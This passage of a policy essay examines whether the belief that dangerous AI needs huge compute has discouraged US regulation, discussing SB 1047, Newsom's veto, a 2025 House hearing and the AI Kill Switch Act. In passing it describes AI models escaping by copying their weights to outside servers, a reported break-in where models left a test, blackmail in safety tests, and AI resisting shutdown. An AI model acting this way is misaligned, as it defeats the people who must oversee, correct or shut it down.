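Barnett considers several of the political obstacles reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. He points out that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI today but might if they came to fear a catastrophe. The dangerous model might already exist by then.

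Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be dangerous. Barnett therefore recommends acting before a clear warning. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. None of these steps would stop AI development now, but without them governments may later be unable to find the chips they want to switch off.

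## Whether the belief has made legislators less willing to regulate

A legislator who accepted the containment argument would have little reason to vote for new AI laws, but there is hardly any direct evidence that the argument has made legislators less willing to regulate. In the hearings, bills and veto message discussed below, no legislator opposed regulation on the ground that dangerous AI needs too much compute. The belief has influenced which developers the laws cover, but that may have made legislators more willing to act, because a law that affects only a few rich companies is easier to pass.

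In principle, the belief could hold back regulation in several ways:

- Legislators might delay, thinking that nobody can build a dangerous AI yet.
- They might write narrow laws that cover only the developers with the largest training runs.
- They might trust a switch, assuming that somebody can always turn a model off in its data centre.

The opposite belief, that dangerous AI will soon run almost anywhere, could lead to resignation, because rules would then seem useless.

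These effects are hard to distinguish from the effects of other motives. A bill's wording can be consistent with the belief even if legislators chose it for unrelated reasons. Delay leaves the least evidence, since a legislator who thinks the danger is decades away has no reason to attend a hearing about it.

### SB 1047's narrow scope

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that many people saw as a possible model for national law. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have covered a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety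 plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down.

The bill would have covered only models that met both the FLOP condition and the cost condition. At the median rental price used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $235 million, so in 2026 a model that met the FLOP condition would also have met the cost condition. If the rent for an H100 fell below about $1.44 an hour, the cost condition would exempt some models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

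The clearest account of why legislators chose these numbers is *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing that June. The staff described the bill as "predicated on the notion that advanced AI models are inherently risky" above a certain amount of compute, about ten times what the most advanced models of the time had used. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause the kind of mass harm the bill was meant to prevent.

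This is direct evidence that a belief about compute narrowed a bill. But the staff used the narrow scope to argue for passing the bill, calling its requirements "not onerous" partly because they applied only to models costing over $100 million. The bill's supporters made a similar point in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which described the covered models as substantially more powerful than any that existed. The state senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1. A bill covering every model would probably have met much more resistance.

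The staff also did not expect the compute requirement to last. They considered it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would one day be capable of mass harm, as data and model designs improved. The final bill therefore let a state agency change the FLOP thresholds starting in 2027, though only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

The staff were more worried about fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, but its guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of further training were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe whatever other people did with up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

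The bill's rules for data centres were narrow too. Operators had to check customers using enough compute to train a covered model, but only on clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 5616, used the same figure to define the data centres it covered. That threshold is sensible for finding the largest training runs, but it would exclude nearly every place where a single copy of a model could run.

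### Open models and the shutdown rule

An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down copies of their models held by the developer or by the operator of a large cluster. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing open models. The Assembly committee then limited the rule to copies the developer controlled, whether modified or not. Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

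A model's weights could therefore have spread to computers that the shutdown rule did not reach. Legislators knew this could happen, because the bill listed the theft or escape of weights among the incidents developers had to report. They excluded copies on other people's computers from the shutdown rule because they did not want to make developers responsible for those computers. This is evidence against the idea that they trusted a switch to stop every copy.

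### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

Taken at face value, Newsom's veto is the opposite of what the containment argument would predict. He refused to sign because he doubted that danger depends on large amounts of compute. He still called for "proactive guardrails" and for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

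Small models may not have been Newsom's main concern, since he could have asked the legislature for a lower threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the likely alternative, restricting how people use a model after somebody has built it unsafely, would be impossible to enforce. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. The important difference is that SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and keep a way to shut their models down.

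What Newsom did later suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the threshold, though he may simply have changed his mind about thresholds. In his message, he mentions near the start that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he complains of "stringent standards". Michigan Public (2024) reported the concern that such rules would burden those companies as they competed in a global race. The Los Angeles Times' headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), also mentioned the industry's opposition.

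Whatever his motives, Newsom was right that a law starting at 10²⁶ FLOP could miss important models, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. But those are general-purpose models from one of the world's richest AI companies, not the small, specialised ones he described.

### The June 2025 hearing and DeepSeek

In June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three experts about AI for an hour and 40 minutes. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is a good place to look for the containment argument because members discussed both computing power and the loss of control over AI.

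Representative Dusty Johnson came closest to the argument's starting point when he said, "It seems as though it will take tremendous computing power to win," and added that this power would come from data centres. He then asked whether it would be risky to have the data centres abroad, and did not conclude that AI could be left alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that "this all runs through compute", and used this as a reason to tighten controls on chip exports to China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was promoting a bill to make advanced chips report their location. At this hearing, the belief that AI needs many chips led people to propose more regulation, at least of the chips.

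Several members worried about the outcome that the containment argument rules out. Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control in any country could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with, but she had run out of time and requested written answers. Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of a rogue AI army and said that advanced AI "should not be released until we know it is safe". Neal Dunn asked about tests in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark told him not to worry, since companies publish such research, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

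Clark did argue for delay in one exchange. Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require checks by an outside party, and Clark answered that it was too early because nobody had yet agreed on the tests. This argument had nothing to do with compute. Clark also told the committee to expect very powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027, so he was not suggesting that the danger was distant.

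Members mostly treated DeepSeek's success with relatively little compute as a case of copying and smuggling, rather than as a reason to doubt that chips would keep advanced AI in a few hands. Nobody concluded from it that controls on compute were pointless. Moolenaar said DeepSeek had used distilled American models. Krishnamoorthi pointed out that it had used Nvidia's chips, which he took as a reason not to sell China the best ones. He and Moolenaar introduced a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said that export controls take time to work and that chips had kept reaching China after the controls began.

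This committee exists to study the rivalry with China, so its members were always likely to see DeepSeek as part of that rivalry. A hearing in another committee might have gone differently.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act could switch off

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Legislators who trusted that AI could already be switched off would probably think a law requiring a switch was unnecessary. Lieu warned that AI systems can "even resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). At the June 2025 hearing, Moran had said that America could win the AI race "if we will just get out of the way", but he had also worried about AI that acts in ways people cannot control.

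News reports connected the bill with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the printed draft is dated July 13, so the disclosure cannot have been the reason for writing it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and if the company operating it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48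 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day.

At the median rental price used earlier, $100 million buys about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the threshold in the state laws, so the bill would cover some models that those laws do not. It might cover more if officials counted the experiments behind a model as well as its final training run, since the text refers to compute used to develop a system. But as computing gets cheaper, $100 million would buy more of it, while better methods would reduce the amount a dangerous model needs, so such a model could fall below the threshold. The department could correct for this when it makes its required annual update to the definitions.

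The bill also has stronger requirements for reporting escapes than the state laws do. A company would have to report a model that gained access to its own weights without permission while pursuing an unintended goal, even if nobody was hurt.

The bill could do little about a copy outside the developer's servers. Suppose a covered model copied itself to a rented server. The developer would report this within 15 days, although copying a terabyte of weights can take little more than two hours. The department could then order the developer to shut the model down. The developer would stop its own copies, but the one on the rented server would keep running. The department could demand documents and testimony to look for that copy. But the bill does not let it order the server's owner to switch the copy off, unless the owner is a cloud company that itself sold access to the model and earned enough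 from it to be covered. Police might be able to seize the server under other laws.

The same gap applies to open-weight models that people run on their own hardware. The drafters had thought about such models, because the department must consider, when it updates the definitions, how a company makes its weights available. But the shutdown power still applies only to companies.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

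These limits are consistent with the belief that dangerous AI stays in its developer's data centre, but the link is only inferred. The sponsors may simply have thought that orders to large American companies were the easiest to write and enforce. Officials had also just seen a similar power work. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It could do this because it controlled access to the models. Lieu and Moran still thought a new law was needed.

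At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

### Whether legislators have given up

A legislator resigned to the spread of AI would argue that laws are useless because AI will soon run on ordinary hardware. The parts of this argument appear in the record, but people used them to support different conclusions. Newsom thought small models might be dangerous and wanted other rules. At the June 2025 hearing, Beall said Chinese developers could download the weights of open models, and he urged Congress to decide when a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

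The most pessimistic statement came from Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, at a House roundtable in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that he said he had no "faith in this institution" to set sensible limits on AI. His pessimism was about Congress rather than whether rules could work.

Some legislators have proposed much stronger laws. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI unless they gave the government information about it, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason reported in November 2026 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's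 AI...*

A ban based on traits could apply to a model however little compute it took to train, and it would take effect before anyone had built a superintelligent system. But as the headline suggests, traits broad enough to catch a dangerous system early may also describe systems people already use. The bill has not become law, and two sponsors are weak evidence about Congress as a whole. They do show that worry about advanced AI can lead legislators to propose a ban rather than give up on regulation.

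### What surveys have asked

Judging by their published summaries, none of the surveys of American officials included a question about how much hardware AI needs to run or whether it could operate outside a data centre, so they can't show how common the containment belief is among legislators.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) is the most useful for showing change because it surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI much better known. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republicans shifted towards majority support between surveys. However, local officials do not write the laws discussed here, and the questions concerned matters such as privacy, unemployment and safety.

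Daniel Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* examines how AI policy becomes a partisan issue, using answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Partisanship is a possible explanation for reluctance to regulate, but it is a different one from the belief that the need for computing power will keep advanced AI contained.

Smaller polls suggest that many people in government are undecided or thinking about other questions. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of Ohio's legislature answered an anonymous poll on AI, and they may not be typical. Most used AI in their work, but Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes confusion about how to regulate it and who should. Among congressional staff, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies'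 *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

Nobody has tested whether the belief that dangerous AI is confined to a few buildings influences legislators, but there is some reason to expect that it does. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024) describes an experiment that Purdue University researchers ran on state legislators in late 2021, in which stories about AI's effects on society mattered as much as expert information. The containment belief is itself a simple, memorable story. To test its influence, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators that a server renting for $20,000 a month can run a leading open-weight model, then compare the two halves' support for regulation.

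### Other reasons for holding back

Legislators have given other reasons for regulating slowly, and the most common in Congress is competition with China. At the June 2025 hearing, Johnson said that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked how much safety might reduce speed. Thomas Mahnken, a defence expert, told him that too much concern for safety could certainly slow the country down. Clark disputed the trade-off, comparing safe AI to cars that sell better because they have airbags. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi called some of the members' questions about loss of control excellent, but complained that most of the hearing was about winning. Even members who wanted more safety rules talked about the need to beat China.

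Fear that China will catch up is a better-supported explanation for legislators' reluctance to regulate than belief in containment, because legislators state that fear in their own words. Those who hold it do not believe that advanced AI will stay in a few safe hands. They may still believe that it will stay in large data centres, since a rival government could own some of those.

Industry lobbying is another likely cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 1047. In 2025, congressional Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large spending and tax bill. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that many people saw this as a win for AI companies, which feared that state rules would hamper the technology. Seventeen Republican governors were among those who objected, and Congress dropped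 the moratorium. There is good evidence of what companies wanted, but less evidence of how much they influenced any particular legislator. Companies could also use the containment argument in their lobbying, though the objections to SB 1047 described above concerned legal liability and unworkable rules.

The moratorium was part of a larger dispute about whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state law. At the hearing, Darin LaHood worried about a patchwork of state rules, while Seth Moulton feared losing what states could learn by trying different approaches. The dispute continued into late 2026. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A revised outline from one of its sponsors would keep stronger state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum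 that states can exceed. People on both sides can want regulation and still block each other's bills. Legal Dive reported that after the SB 1047 veto, Wiener blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis" for the lack of binding rules.

Legislators also have more immediate problems to consider. At the April 2026 roundtable, members raised how chatbots handle government data, fake pornographic images, energy use and the role of AI in war. Eric Burlison asked how districts could attract AI companies. Only some of the discussion was about catastrophe, as when Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Newsom showed the same preference for existing problems in his veto message, writing that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. Legislators with these priorities might put off laws about dangerous autonomy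 without having any opinion about how much compute it needs.

The EU offers a partial check on the American evidence. Its legislators also chose a compute threshold, so they too thought compute was a useful guide to danger. But they set it at a tenth of California's figure and made the duties binding before any of the American state laws took effect. Legislators can evidently believe that the most dangerous models need a lot of compute and still regulate them. The UK has relied on a voluntary code for frontier AI, which could reflect a belief that the need for compute will keep AI contained, but could just as easily reflect a wish to attract AI companies.
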